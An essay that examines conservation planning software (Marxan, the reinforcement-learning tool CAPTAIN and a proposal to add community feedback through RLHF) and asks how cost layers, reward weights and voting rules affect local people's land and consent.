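Locking out Unit 1 raises the plan's cost by 11 in this example. It can also make the problem impossible to solve. If Unit 3 did not exist, no plan could include species B, and the planner would have to lower the target or ask the community whether it would accept some form of protection. I think this is an advantage, because people then have to discuss a conflict that would be hidden in the total if the planner used a cost layer. But a planner can only lock out land that somebody has mapped, and some communities want protection, for example against loggers.

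### Whose losses the cost layer counts

Adams (2024), in *Costs in conservation*, focuses on three kinds of cost: the price of acquiring land or rights, the expense of managing a site, and the opportunity cost, which is what people forgo when they can no longer use a place as before. The choice of which costs to include strongly affects which sites the algorithm selects, because costs usually vary more from place to place than species do.

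In *Opportunity costs*, Adams, Pressey and Naidoo (2010) tested what happens when planners count only one group's losses. They examined plans for expanding the Mbaracayú Forest Biosphere Reserve in Paraguay, where the land users included subsistence smallholders, local ranchers and multinational soybean producers. The table shows the opportunity costs in millions of dollars, as Adams later reported them. The figures marked "about" come from adding or subtracting the others.

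| What the plan minimises | Smallholders | Ranchers | Soybean producers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's losses combined | 1.2 | 1.5 | about 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Smallholders' losses | 0.3 | about 4.1 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Soybean producers' losses | 3.7 with ranchers | 3.7 with smallholders | 0.05 | about 3.75 |

The plan with the lowest total cost puts 40% of that cost on smallholders. A plan that shields them saves them $0.9 million but raises the total by $2.7 million, or $3 for every dollar they save. Adams suggests this second plan may be fairer because people better able to bear the costs carry more of them. That is true of the soybean companies, but most of the extra cost seems to fall on local ranchers, and whether they can afford it depends on who those ranchers are.

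Choosing the first plan and compensating the smallholders might be cheaper, but it works only if somebody pays them and money can replace what they lost. The Endorois families evicted from Lake Bogoria waited more than a decade for compensation. Analysts also often estimate opportunity costs from commodity prices, which can undervalue food that families grow and eat themselves.

Adding every user to one cost layer can create another problem, because a valuable industry can outweigh all the others. *The Crowded Sea*, a 2014 study of marine planning, estimated the opportunity cost of one reserve network at $2.05 million when it counted only commercial fishing. When the researchers added potential oil and gas, the cost of the resulting plan was about $595 billion, roughly 290,000 times as much. With such a layer, a planner could close every fishing ground and barely change the total cost.

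Planners can instead build a cost layer around local users. *Integrating regional conservation priorities for multiple objectives into national policy* (2015) did this with Marxan for the Coral Triangle, a region of rich marine life that includes Indonesia and the Philippines. For coral reefs, the study used the profits that small-scale fishers would lose as the cost. For mangroves, the researchers had no equivalent figure, so they used population density, which does not show whether a village depends on its mangroves or rarely enters them.

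Adams warns that poor cost data can be worse than none. Even the cost of ordinary land purchases can be extremely uncertain. The government of Queensland, Australia, budgeted $120 million to expand its reserves to 20 million hectares, but later estimates ranged from $214 million to $2.9 billion, depending on the assumptions. In the three-unit example, changing a figure from 10 to 14 changed the outcome from losing the forest to keeping it, and few estimates of what a forest is worth to its users can be that precise.

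### The price of a fairer plan

Shielding smallholders was expensive in Paraguay, but other experiments have found cheaper ways to spread losses more evenly. Ben Halpern and co-authors tested the trade-offs between conservation, cost and equity in a 2013 paper. Halpern said in a UC Santa Barbara news release that people often regard solutions that are effective, cost-efficient and equitable as "the holy grail".

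Part of that work compared marine protected areas affecting several fishing communities. The researchers measured equity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. *Equity trade-offs in conservation decision making* (Law, Bennett and colleagues, 2018), a conceptual critique with no experiment of its own, reports that they found planners could make the outcome much more equal for little extra cost.

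Law and colleagues object that an equal distribution may not be a fair one. Suppose a plan reduces the annual catch of each of two villages by 10 tonnes of fish. The Gini coefficient of those losses is 0, which means they are perfectly equal. But if one village used to catch 20 tonnes and the other 200, the first has lost half its catch and the second only 5%. The villages may also differ in population, or in whether people have other work. Law and colleagues accept that equal shares are a reasonable default when nobody knows what people need, but planners can usually find out by asking.

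Planners can also give each group its own objective. Gurney, Pressey and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and equitable design of marine protected areas in Fiji*, tried this for no-take reserves in Fiji's Kubulau district. They varied whether the program treated fishing as a cost to minimise or an objective to meet, and whether it treated fishers as one group or several.

Low to middling biodiversity objectives caused fairly small losses in catches and equity, presumably because a plan could still avoid the best fishing grounds, but the losses grew faster as the researchers raised the objectives further. The trade-off was mildest when each group of fishers had an explicit objective. The methods needed similar data and expertise but produced plans with very different effects on local people, so limited data would be a poor reason for using the least fair method.

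An objective for a group still has to include everyone in the group. *Addressing distribution equity in spatial conservation prioritization for small-scale fisheries* (Kockel, Ban and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Sogod Bay in the Philippines. Before the study, no map showed where people fished in the bay, and local counts of fishers did not consistently include women, people who used less common methods, or unregistered fishers.

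The researchers asked 779 fishers from 79 communities to map where people from their community had fished in the previous year. They defined 24 fishing methods, from boat fishing to gathering shellfish on foot. They then made plans from three versions of this data using Marxan with Zones, a form of Marxan that can handle several social factors at once. The three datasets differed in whether they included every fishing method or only the dominant ones, and whether they recorded fishing by community or only by municipality.

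All the plans met the habitat targets and protected similar areas, but the losses fell unequally when the data left out minority fisheries or differences between communities. The fairer plan needed little or no extra area. Most of the extra work was mapping, which took three to six hours per community.

Planners without such detailed objectives can still compare plans before choosing one. Chapman, Oestreich and colleagues, in *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms for high seas conservation*, recommend generating many plans that are nearly as good as the best one and checking who would gain and lose under each. They argue that unfairness comes from the values and data that people put into an algorithm, not from the method of optimisation. This fits the Fijian and Philippine results. However, comparing plans cannot reveal losses missing from the data, and the near-optimal plans may not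 include a fair one.

Conservationists often say that fair plans are more likely to succeed. Klein, McKinnon and colleagues considered this possible but found that researchers had done little to test it. The case for avoiding harm to a community should not depend on whether fairness makes a plan more likely to succeed.

### How CAPTAIN learns

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, describe how they trained CAPTAIN with it. Silvestro (2024), in *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation*, compares the training to a video game that a player has to repeat many times. It works as follows:

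1. The program creates a grid of cells and fills them with individuals of many species, which die, reproduce and spread. The climate changes, and human disturbance, such as logging or trawling, increases. Disturbance kills more individuals of sensitive species and reduces how many can live in a cell.
2. The agent, meaning the part of the program that makes decisions, receives a summary of each planning unit. The summary includes how many of its species have no protection elsewhere, how many are rare, and what the unit costs compared with the remaining budget.
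3. A small neural network, a set of adjustable calculations, turns each summary into a score and then into a probability of selection. The agent selects a unit, usually one at each time step. Disturbance there immediately drops to a low level and stays low, except near the edges.
4. At the end, the agent receives a reward for the species that survive. The researchers can value all species equally, or give more weight to commercially valuable or evolutionarily distinctive ones.
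5. The program adjusts the network and starts again.

The adjustment method is called evolution strategies. The program makes copies of the network, changes the settings of each copy slightly at random, and runs a whole simulation with each one:

new settings = old settings + 0.1 × average of [(reward of copy − usual reward) × random change in copy]

The method adjusts the settings toward changes that lead to more surviving species than usual and away from changes that lead to fewer. Because it compares only final rewards, it does not show which of the agent's decisions was responsible for the result.

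The simulation represents residents only as disturbance and cost. It does not model people going hungry when a unit becomes protected, or returning to it illegally. A family's field and a mining company's pit both count as disturbance, and removing either can only increase the agent's reward. Researchers could change that reward, and one proposal would add community feedback, but the 2022 version rewards only species outcomes or the amount of protected area.

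### CAPTAIN against Marxan

Silvestro and colleagues first compared CAPTAIN with random selection in 250 simulated worlds. When the agent received full information about species at every time step, it protected 26% more species on average. With simple records of which species were present, including the kind of errors that volunteers make, it protected 24.9% more. With a single full survey at the start, it protected 20% more.

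The researchers then compared CAPTAIN with Marxan. When both programs had to spend the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of the simulations and reduced species losses by 9.2% on average. When they added one unit at a time and CAPTAIN received updated information, it did better in 77.2% of the simulations and reduced losses by 18.5%.

CAPTAIN had some advantages in these tests. It had trained in worlds made by the same simulator, and its goal was to prevent extinctions within a budget. Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet fixed targets, so the researchers had to add a budget limit.

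They also tested both programs on real data for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The map had 22,394 units, each five kilometres across, and the budget could cover at most 10% of them. The target was to protect at least 10% of every species' potential range.

| Result in Madagascar | CAPTAIN | Marxan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the target for every species | 68% | 2% at most |
| Median share of a species' range protected | 22% | 14% |

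The gap is large, and removing a Marxan setting that favours compact reserves did not close it. The comparison did not include an exact optimiser such as prioritizr, so it does not show how close either program came to the best possible plan. It also tested only how well the plans covered trees. A plan that protects more trees within the same budget could take more or less land from the people who live there.

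### Why lightly used land is cheap

In Madagascar, the researchers set the cost of each unit in proportion to the human threats there, following an earlier Marxan study that supplied the data. This makes some sense because protecting heavily used land usually means paying more people to stop using it, and guarding it may be harder. Setting costs this way also steers the plan away from towns and busy farmland.

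Using human disturbance as a measure of cost assigns a low cost to lightly used land, even when people depend on it. Suppose disturbance runs from 0 to 1, and a forest where people hunt and gather scores 0.1 while a commercial plantation scores 0.8. The planning algorithm then assigns the forest one-eighth of the plantation's protection cost. This cost reflects how much people have changed the forest, not how much they would lose without it, so communities that use their forest lightly lower the assigned cost of taking it from them.

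Disturbance also affected the species data. The tree maps showed where each species could grow, so the researchers estimated which trees were still present with a simple formula:

probability that a species is present = 1 − (its sensitivity × disturbance in the unit)

For a species with a sensitivity of 0.5, the probability is 95% in the forest and 60% on the plantation. The formula makes ecological sense, since clearing land removes trees. Combined with the cost rule, however, it makes the community's forest attractive because the forest is both cheaper and probably richer in species. Any errors in the disturbance map would affect both calculations.

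Rewarding area alone would make this worse. When Silvestro and colleagues trained the agent to maximise the area protected, it bought the cheapest cells. It protected 27.6% more cells than random selection, but 13.6% more species were lost. Where cost rises with disturbance, the cheapest cells are the lightly used ones. A government using such a tool to reach 30% as cheaply as possible could therefore restrict hunters and herders and still do poorly for wildlife.

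CAPTAIN does not require this cost rule. Users can give every cell the same cost or supply their own cost layer. *Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany* (Horn, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) used the program to select 30% of the forest sites in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, with and without opportunity costs. Outcomes for the most endangered birds were similarly strong either way. This result is encouraging, but the study covers ten bird species in one rich region, and a figure for opportunity costs may not include everyone who uses a forest.

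Silvestro says that people, not AI programs, should consider the cultural value of land and the fair distribution of resources. This is right about who should decide, but if officials consider those matters only after they receive the map, they start from a plan in which somebody's forest has already been selected because it seemed cheap to protect.

### Finer steps in New Zealand waters

In November 2026, *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues) tested a newer version of CAPTAIN on marine data from New Zealand covering 583 species. The agent could protect 17,000 cells. The researchers wanted to replace evolution strategies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that estimates how much each decision contributed to the reward.

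They also reduced the number of cells the agent chose at a time from 1,000 to 50. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained the old method to choose 50 cells at a time. The table shows how many species the model projected would be in the two highest risk categories of the IUCN Red List, the standard list of threatened species.

| Training method | Cells chosen at each step | Endangered | Critically Endangered | Training time |
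|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 12 | 60 | None |
| Evolution strategies | 1,000 | 4 | 5 | Not given |
| Evolution strategies | 50 | 0 | 5 | About 58 hours |
| PPO | 50 | 0 | 6 | About 19 hours |

With smaller steps, both methods left no species in the Endangered category, so the new optimiser did not cause the improvement. A likely explanation is that the agent could reconsider what was still missing after every 50 cells. PPO did cut training time by about two-thirds, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so small differences such as 5 against 6 mean little.

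The researchers also tried a version of PPO that learned the range of possible outcomes instead of only the average. It did about as well for the most threatened species, again leaving none Endangered and five Critically Endangered, but its map differed by 48% from each of the other two small-step plans. Very different sets of places can therefore give similar results for species. This supports screening near-optimal plans for fairness, because planners who know where important fishing grounds are may have a lot of freedom to avoid them.

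The model's new reward compared the ecological value of the chosen cells with the average for the cells still available, and had no separate term for fishing communities' losses. Quintero Ossa and colleagues say that turning a recommendation into a protected area involves legal, political and stakeholder processes outside the model. They intend the tool to inform people's decisions rather than make them.

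The same model has a rule that the agent cannot break: it can never protect more than 17,000 cells. Reinforcement learning would also allow a similar rule that locks out cells a community has reserved.

### Policy choices in a reward for Lake Malawi

Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, shows more directly how a reward can contain policy. The study does not select protected areas. Its agent converts land from one use to another in a square 25 kilometres across on the lake's western shore, where crops cover about 24% of the area and rangeland nearly 20%. The reward at each step is the resulting change in total value:

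reward = value after the change − value before it

Part of that value is a yearly dollar figure per hectare, meant to represent the benefits each type of land provides. Yao took the relative values of different land types from a global study and adjusted them using a valuation of a wetland in southern Malawi. In the main version, Yao multiplied the value of crops by 1.35 to represent regenerative farming, which aims to restore the soil. The last column shows how much the total would rise if the agent converted one hectare of rangeland.

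| Land use | Value per hectare per year | Gain from converting rangeland |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, with the increase | $332 | $148 |
| Built area | $295 | $111 |
| Crops, without the increase | $246 | $62 |
| Trees | $238 | $54 |
| Rangeland | $184 | None |

Building on rangeland is worth more than farming it unless the crop value is increased, and the study's results changed accordingly. When the reward contained only the dollar values, with crops at the lower figure, the agent spread buildings aggressively. Yao then added bonuses for keeping forests, fields and buildings in connected blocks and for planting trees by the water, and a penalty for putting fields or buildings there. With these additions, the agent made a mixture of changes and built more compactly. When the crop value was raised as well, the agent mainly created cropland, at the expense of rangeland and bare ground.

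Nobody voted on the figure of 1.35, which determined whether the plan favoured fields or buildings. Neither version of the plan favours herders who need the rangeland. Rangeland would have to be valued at $148 more per hectare to prevent its conversion to crops on dollar values alone. The bonus for connected cropland, which has four times the weight of the bonus for connected forest, could raise the required increase further.

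Yao argues that weights like these are more flexible than hard constraints alone, because planners can adjust them as priorities change. This flexibility is useful for preferences, such as how compact a town should be, but it is a weakness if a weight is all that protects somebody's land, since a later planner can reduce it.

Along the shore, the study uses both a hard rule that prevents the agent from creating new fields or buildings beside the water and a penalty that encourages it to remove existing ones. The rule worked every time because the agent could not choose a forbidden action. Although the penalty had the largest weight of all the spatial terms, the agent did not remove every existing field and building. Yao suspects this was partly because the agent's input did not show where the water was.

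A much simpler method tried every permitted change at each step and chose the one that raised the total most. It beat the trained agent on all 24 test areas, with an average gain of 12.95 against 8.50, and removed the shoreline penalty completely. Planners should therefore check whether a simple rule works well enough before they use reinforcement learning, especially as residents would find the simple rule easier to question.

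A hard limit has no effect if it is set too high. Yao's program stops a run if the amount of water vapour released by soil and plants, which is part of the local water cycle, falls by more than a set percentage. That percentage is 100%, so no plan could exceed the limit.

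## The theory of adding community preferences to an algorithm

CAPTAIN's 2022 reward left out residents' wishes, and its developers now want to include them. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose doing this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program learns part of its reward from people's stated preferences. AI companies use the same technique to train chatbots.

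The proposal is a design that nobody has tried with a community yet, and it includes no experimental results. Silvestro and colleagues posted a first version in November 2025 and a much longer one in August 2026. Three of the five authors list Captain Technologies, a company that shares the software's name, among their affiliations.

They argue that regional planning and local projects both have weaknesses. Regional planners often have no direct contact with the people who live on the land. Local projects may lack the money to resist damaging industries, may overlook species that are rare across a whole region, and may struggle where war or displacement has weakened a community's institutions.

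### The five steps

1. The agent trains on large-scale data about species, threats and costs, as CAPTAIN already does.
2. It produces a first map of priorities, which can cover a much larger area than the one where planners will consult people.
3. Language models play the parts of local people, so that the developers can check how the software handles feedback.
4. Real residents and other stakeholders respond to the map, for example in citizens' assemblies, surveys or meetings with landowners.
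5. The program turns their responses into part of the reward and optimises again.

Planners repeat steps 4 and 5 until they have a satisfactory plan, but the proposal does not specify who decides whether a plan is satisfactory. Residents join at step 4, after the agent has drawn a map that may include their forest. They can still change that map, which is better than learning about it after a minister has approved it. But the plans they compare all come from an agent built to select land for conservation, so "no new protected area" may not be among the options.

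### Turning answers into numbers

The proposal covers three forms of feedback. In the first, residents see two plans and choose the one they prefer. The program converts their choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from the 1950s:

probability of choosing Plan A over Plan B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If two plans have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% will choose A. The program estimates the scores from residents' answers, so if 75 of 100 residents choose A, it puts A's score about 1.1 above B's. It can then estimate scores for plans that nobody has seen. This matters because ten plans already make 45 pairs, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good preference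 data can be slow and expensive to collect.

Asking each person for only one comparison can hide a serious conflict. If residents split evenly between two plans, the model gives the plans equal scores whether nobody minds which one goes ahead or each plan would take pasture from a different half of the residents. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions.

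The choice of plans to compare also affects the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and a flexible model, Bradley-Terry scores rank each option by the average share of people who prefer it to its rivals. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer Plan X to Plan Y, so X ranks first. The agent then adds Plan Z, a near copy of Y that everyone likes slightly less than Y. Y's average rises from 40% to 70% because all 100 residents prefer it to Z, while X's stays at about 60%, so Y now ranks above X even though no resident's preference between them has changed.

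| Plan | Share preferring it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

Plan Y now ranks first, although no resident has changed their mind. CAPTAIN's agent would generate the plans that residents compare, so its developers would have to guard against such shifts. Halpern and colleagues describe giving near-duplicates less weight as one remedy, but somebody then has to define how similar two plans must be to count as near-duplicates.

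Another difficulty is that people sometimes base their answers on something missing from the model's data, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context. A herder may reject a plan because it blocks her route to water. If the map doesn't show the route, the program may wrongly infer that she dislikes some other feature of the plan, and repeat that mistake with new plans.

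The second form of feedback would let residents mark routes, hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map. The program would then spread each mark over the surrounding land to make a smooth surface of penalties or rewards. This suits a hunting ground with no sharp edge, but it would blur the boundary of a burial ground. One of the suggested methods, kernel density estimation, also adds nearby marks together. In its basic form, it would give a fishing ground marked by 200 people far more weight than a sacred site marked by the three elders who know where it is.

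The third form is spoken or written comments. A language model converts each comment into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to comments with similar meanings, and the program looks for patterns in the lists. People can raise matters that no pair of maps would cover. However, the conversion might lose the difference between "move this boundary" and "we don't want a park", and residents would find it very hard to check whether it had. Silvestro and colleagues warn that the training data of commercial language models severely under-represent Indigenous knowledge. Their warning is about simulated residents, but a model with the same gaps could also misread comments from real ones.

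### Who sets α

The program has to weigh all this feedback against its biological targets. In the proposal, a number called α, which can be zero or more, sets the relative weight of the human feedback. The usual way to combine two such rewards is to add them, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does:

combined reward = biological reward + α × human reward

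Suppose Plan C scores 20 on biology and 1 with residents, while Plan D scores 12 on biology and 4 with residents.

| α | Plan C | Plan D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | C |
| 1 | 21 | 16 | C |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | C |
| 3 | 23 | 24 | D |

Plan D wins only if 12 + 4α is greater than 20 + α, so α must exceed 8/3, or about 2.67. Whoever sets α therefore decides between the plans, even if every resident prefers D.

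Setting α at 1 does not necessarily give biology and residents' preferences equal weight, because its effect depends on the units of the scores. If an analyst multiplied the residents' scores by ten, to 10 and 40, Plan D would win at any α above 0.27. New data can also change which plan wins, as it can with a cost layer. If a survey raised Plan C's biological score to 26, Plan D would need an α above 4.67 to win.

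Silvestro and colleagues suggest varying α to show the trade-off between conservation gains and residents' preferences. This is better than a single map because residents could see the value of α at which the plan changes and argue about whether the extra species justify the loss. But the proposal doesn't give them, or anyone else, the authority to choose the final value.

### From the average to the worst-off group

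Residents also disagree with one another. Silvestro and colleagues worry about elite capture, in which the people who are loudest, easiest to reach or most comfortable with computers dominate the feedback. They first consider a weighted average of each group's score, with larger weights for vulnerable or previously displaced groups.

They reject it because averaging reduces conflicting preferences to a single number. They cite Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, who argue that AI developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Silvestro and colleagues instead adopt a max-min rule, which selects the plan whose lowest group score is highest:

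chosen plan = the plan with the largest value of min(score from group 1, score from group 2, …)

Suppose three groups score two plans.

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 |

Averaging leads to Plan A, and the max-min rule leads to Plan B. If the third group would lose its fishing ground under Plan A, that is a strong argument for max-min, because the other two groups' satisfaction does not replace the food the third group would lose.

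Silvestro and colleagues also object that maximising an average can lead to a compromise that satisfies nobody. This objection is weaker, because in this example Plan B is the lukewarm compromise, and max-min picks it. A weighted average could also protect the third group if that group's weight were more than 7/3 times each other group's weight, but someone would have to choose that weight. Max-min avoids that choice, but α remains if the max-min score becomes the human part of the combined reward.

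*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the max-min rule for language models. At each training step, the method finds the group that the model serves worst and adjusts the model in that group's favour. In a small experiment, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with the max-min rule wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

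A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate people with two sets of preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is below chance. Max-min training helped the second group even compared with an ordinary model trained on equal numbers from each group. On one dataset, judged by the second group's preferences, the max-min model's answers were better than the starting model's 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary model.

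These results show that a single reward can fail to reflect a minority's preferences, but they are weak evidence about land-use decisions. In the larger experiment, GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the answers. In the smaller one, a film review could satisfy both preferences by being positive and short, but a conservation plan cannot make the same area both a strict reserve and a hunting ground.

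### Who defines the groups

The max-min rule protects only the groups that planners have listed. Suppose they treat groups 1 and 3, which are equal in size, as one village and average their scores. Plan A now scores 5 with the village and 8 with group 2, while Plan B scores 4.5 and 5. The rule picks Plan A because the average hides the 1 out of 10 that some of the villagers gave it.

Silvestro and colleagues would identify groups by mapping stakeholders beforehand. Chakraborty and colleagues let a program sort people by their answers, which could reveal a division that officials had missed. But someone still has to collect answers from the people concerned, and in Sogod Bay the existing counts had not consistently included women or unregistered fishers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that a method can give a group a stronger guarantee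 when its members broadly agree. Treating a divided village as one group therefore weakens the guarantee, even if everyone is included.

Max-min also gives no priority to people with rights over the land. The proposal describes places that hunter-gatherers, fishers, informal miners and extractive industries all use. If planners list a mining company as a group, a plan that closes its mine may give the company the lowest score, and the rule would then adjust the plan in its favour.

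Groups' scores are also hard to compare because, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes, the Bradley-Terry model can recover a person's scores only up to an added constant. Group 3's scores of 1 and 4 predict the same choices as 6 and 9, because the difference is 3 either way. But with 6 and 9, the lowest score is 6 for Plan A and 5 for Plan B, so the rule picks A. Analysts could set a common zero by asking every group to compare each plan with leaving the land as it is. Even then, a gain of 3 might not mean the same thing to a herder as to a hotel owner.

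### Strategic answers

People may also exaggerate if they know how the rule works. Group 1's true scores are 9 for Plan A and 5 for Plan B. If it reports 0 for Plan B instead, it appears to be the group that B would hurt most. The lowest score for B then falls below the lowest score for A, and the rule picks A, the plan Group 1 prefers.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that max-min RLHF is open to this kind of manipulation. They also prove that, with k people giving feedback, any fully manipulation-proof method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. They propose a method based on medians that, under some assumptions, greatly reduces the incentive to manipulate.

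Conitzer and colleagues use an example to show how medians limit the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three people truthfully rate something 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, but the median stays at 6. The same property means that a minority's low scores may not affect the result. Plan A has a median score of 8 and Plan B has a median of 5, so choosing by median would select Plan A, even though it would ruin the third group.

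Planners need not distrust every strong objection, however. A community that officials have ignored for years has good reason to answer forcefully, and people may understate their use of a forest if the law treats hunting there as poaching. Planners would probably learn more about either problem by talking to the community than by improving the formula.

### A preference and a veto

Suppose the third group would agree only to a plan that it scores at 6 or more. It scores Plan A at 1 and Plan B at 4, so neither plan has its consent. The max-min rule still picks B, because it selects the best plan on the list. The program has taken the group's preference into account, but the group has not been able to refuse.

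Max-min can even pass over a plan that every group would accept. Suppose groups 1 and 2 would accept any score of 4 or more, while group 3 still needs 6. They score Plan E at 4, 5 and 6, and Plan F at 5, 5 and 5. All three groups would accept E, but the rule picks F because its lowest score is higher.

A veto works like locking out a planning unit, but it applies to whole plans:

choose the best plan, but only from plans that every group with a right to refuse has accepted

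If no plan passes, the government has to renegotiate or leave the land alone, whatever the value of α.

Setting the minimum score at 6 would not give the group a veto, because the score is only a prediction of what they would accept. People may refuse a plan they like because officials withheld information or because they want more time. They may also accept a low-scoring plan in return for legal title to the rest of their land. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) therefore requires an answer from the people concerned, which a program can only record.

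Researchers have studied other rules that give people blocking power, but under most of them that power depends on the size of the group. The best known is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives each voter an equal share of veto power, so a group with 5% of the voters can block roughly 5% of the options (*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, 2026). *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows that the rule can work in reinforcement learning with several people's rewards, and *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists wind farm siting and nuclear waste among its applications. The rule would protect minorities better than an average does, but if 50 of 100 plans took the forest of a community with 5% of the voters, that community could block only about five of them.

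Approval thresholds have a similar limit. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which compares ways of giving groups blocking power, shows that under a rule requiring 80% approval, a group with 20% of the voters or fewer cannot block a measure on its own. But an Indigenous people's right to refuse a measure on its own territory does not depend on its share of the voters.

Silvestro and colleagues accept that no single plan can satisfy groups whose views are very different. When views differ that much, they want the program to produce several admissible plans for people to discuss. This is a sensible use of the method, as long as the people whose land is at stake can reject every one of the plans.

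### Language models as simulated stakeholders

At step 3, language models play roles such as a local official or a community representative and give feedback on plans. The developers want to use them to find out which form of feedback the software handles best, how much feedback it takes to change a plan, and what happens when the feedback is contradictory. Testing with models first would avoid wasting people's time on software that doesn't work.

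The proposal limits simulated stakeholders to engineering use, "never as a substitute for genuine stakeholder engagement". Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot reproduce residents' authority or experience, however careful the prompt. The first version, *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs* (Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli), also proposed using simulated stakeholders to help spot conflicts with priorities that communities had stated. The second version drops that task.

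However, the software would not enforce these limits. Simulated feedback has to take the same form as real feedback to be useful for testing. A ministry rushing to meet the 2030 deadline could therefore stop after step 3 and publish a plan with "stakeholder scores" that no resident had given. An independent reviewer would need records of who took part, when and where, to distinguish simulated scores from real ones.

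Even if planners still consult residents, the simulation could also affect how they do it. If 50 answers from simulated villagers are enough to change the plan, planners may decide that 50 real answers are enough. If the software handles ranked plans better than conversation, they may ask residents to rank plans rather than discuss them. Conitzer and colleagues discuss models that predict an individual's ratings, and expect them to work only for people and questions like those in the training data. Remote communities are among the least likely to meet that condition.

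Planners may also use public data to predict what communities will do. Pienkowski (2026) used machine learning to predict where community forestry would be established among 539,221 settlements in Zambia. Such a forecast could help an organisation decide where to start conversations, but predicting that a settlement is likely to take part does not mean it has agreed to.

### What the design could add

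The proposal's greatest strength is that it connects local feedback to a regional plan. People at a village workshop cannot easily work out whether a wildlife corridor would still function if the boundary moved, or which other forest contains the same rare trees. CAPTAIN could recalculate the plan for the whole region and show the village, its neighbours and the ministry what each change would do. If another site could replace a community's hunting ground in the plan with little biological loss, the community would have a much stronger argument than an objection alone.

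The program is also small enough to run offline on a local computer, so the community could keep custody of maps of sacred sites, records of animals that poachers target and people's private preferences. Silvestro and colleagues want the software to be open source, well documented and used alongside established planning methods. They also recognise that residents may want benefits such as tourism income, security or stronger property rights in return for restrictions.

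Running the program would still take expertise that few villages have. The proposal gives this job to conservation charities, universities and civil society groups, which would act as neutral facilitators. A university may be able to do that, but a charity that raises money for a new park, or manages one, has a stake in where the park's boundary goes. Communities would be in a stronger position if they could choose the facilitator and pay for their own analyst.

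A trial could grow out of PEACE, a research project that helps fund Silvestro's work. The proposal cites PEACE as an example of community workshops and surveys. Marburg University's *New Approaches to Nature Conservation in Africa* (2026) describes a 36-month project that began in April 2026 and includes citizens' assemblies and learning games about problems such as elephants destroying crops. The description doesn't mention RLHF. The project builds on earlier assemblies in Bogotá, where about nine in ten participants said they had a genuine chance to influence decisions. Researchers testing CAPTAIN could ask residents the same question and also check how far the boundary moved after they answered.

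## Planning and patrol software observed in use

Nobody has yet tried CAPTAIN's feedback design with a real community, but governments have used simpler planning software for more than twenty years. Two marine plans, one in Australia and one in Canada, show what can happen to a map of priorities once fishers, Indigenous peoples and politicians negotiate over it. Managers of protected areas also use software to decide where rangers patrol, and some monitor the land with cameras and drones.

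### The Great Barrier Reef

In the late 1990s, less than 5% of Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park was in no-take zones, which ban fishing. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA) rezoned the whole park, which is about the size of Japan, between 1999 and 2004 and raised the share to just over 33%. *Ensuring effective and transformative policy reform* (Day, 2020) describes the rezoning. Day directed it and later interviewed other people who took part, including some who had opposed it.

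An independent committee of scientists set the ecological goals. It recommended 11 principles, including one to protect at least 20% of each bioregion (a broad type of habitat). A second committee, which included representatives of the fishing industry and an Aboriginal organisation, added four social, economic and cultural principles. These included recognising social costs and placing no-take zones where they would fit best with existing uses. The scientists meant 20% as a minimum, but many people took it as the total for the whole reef and could not understand why the final figure was a third.

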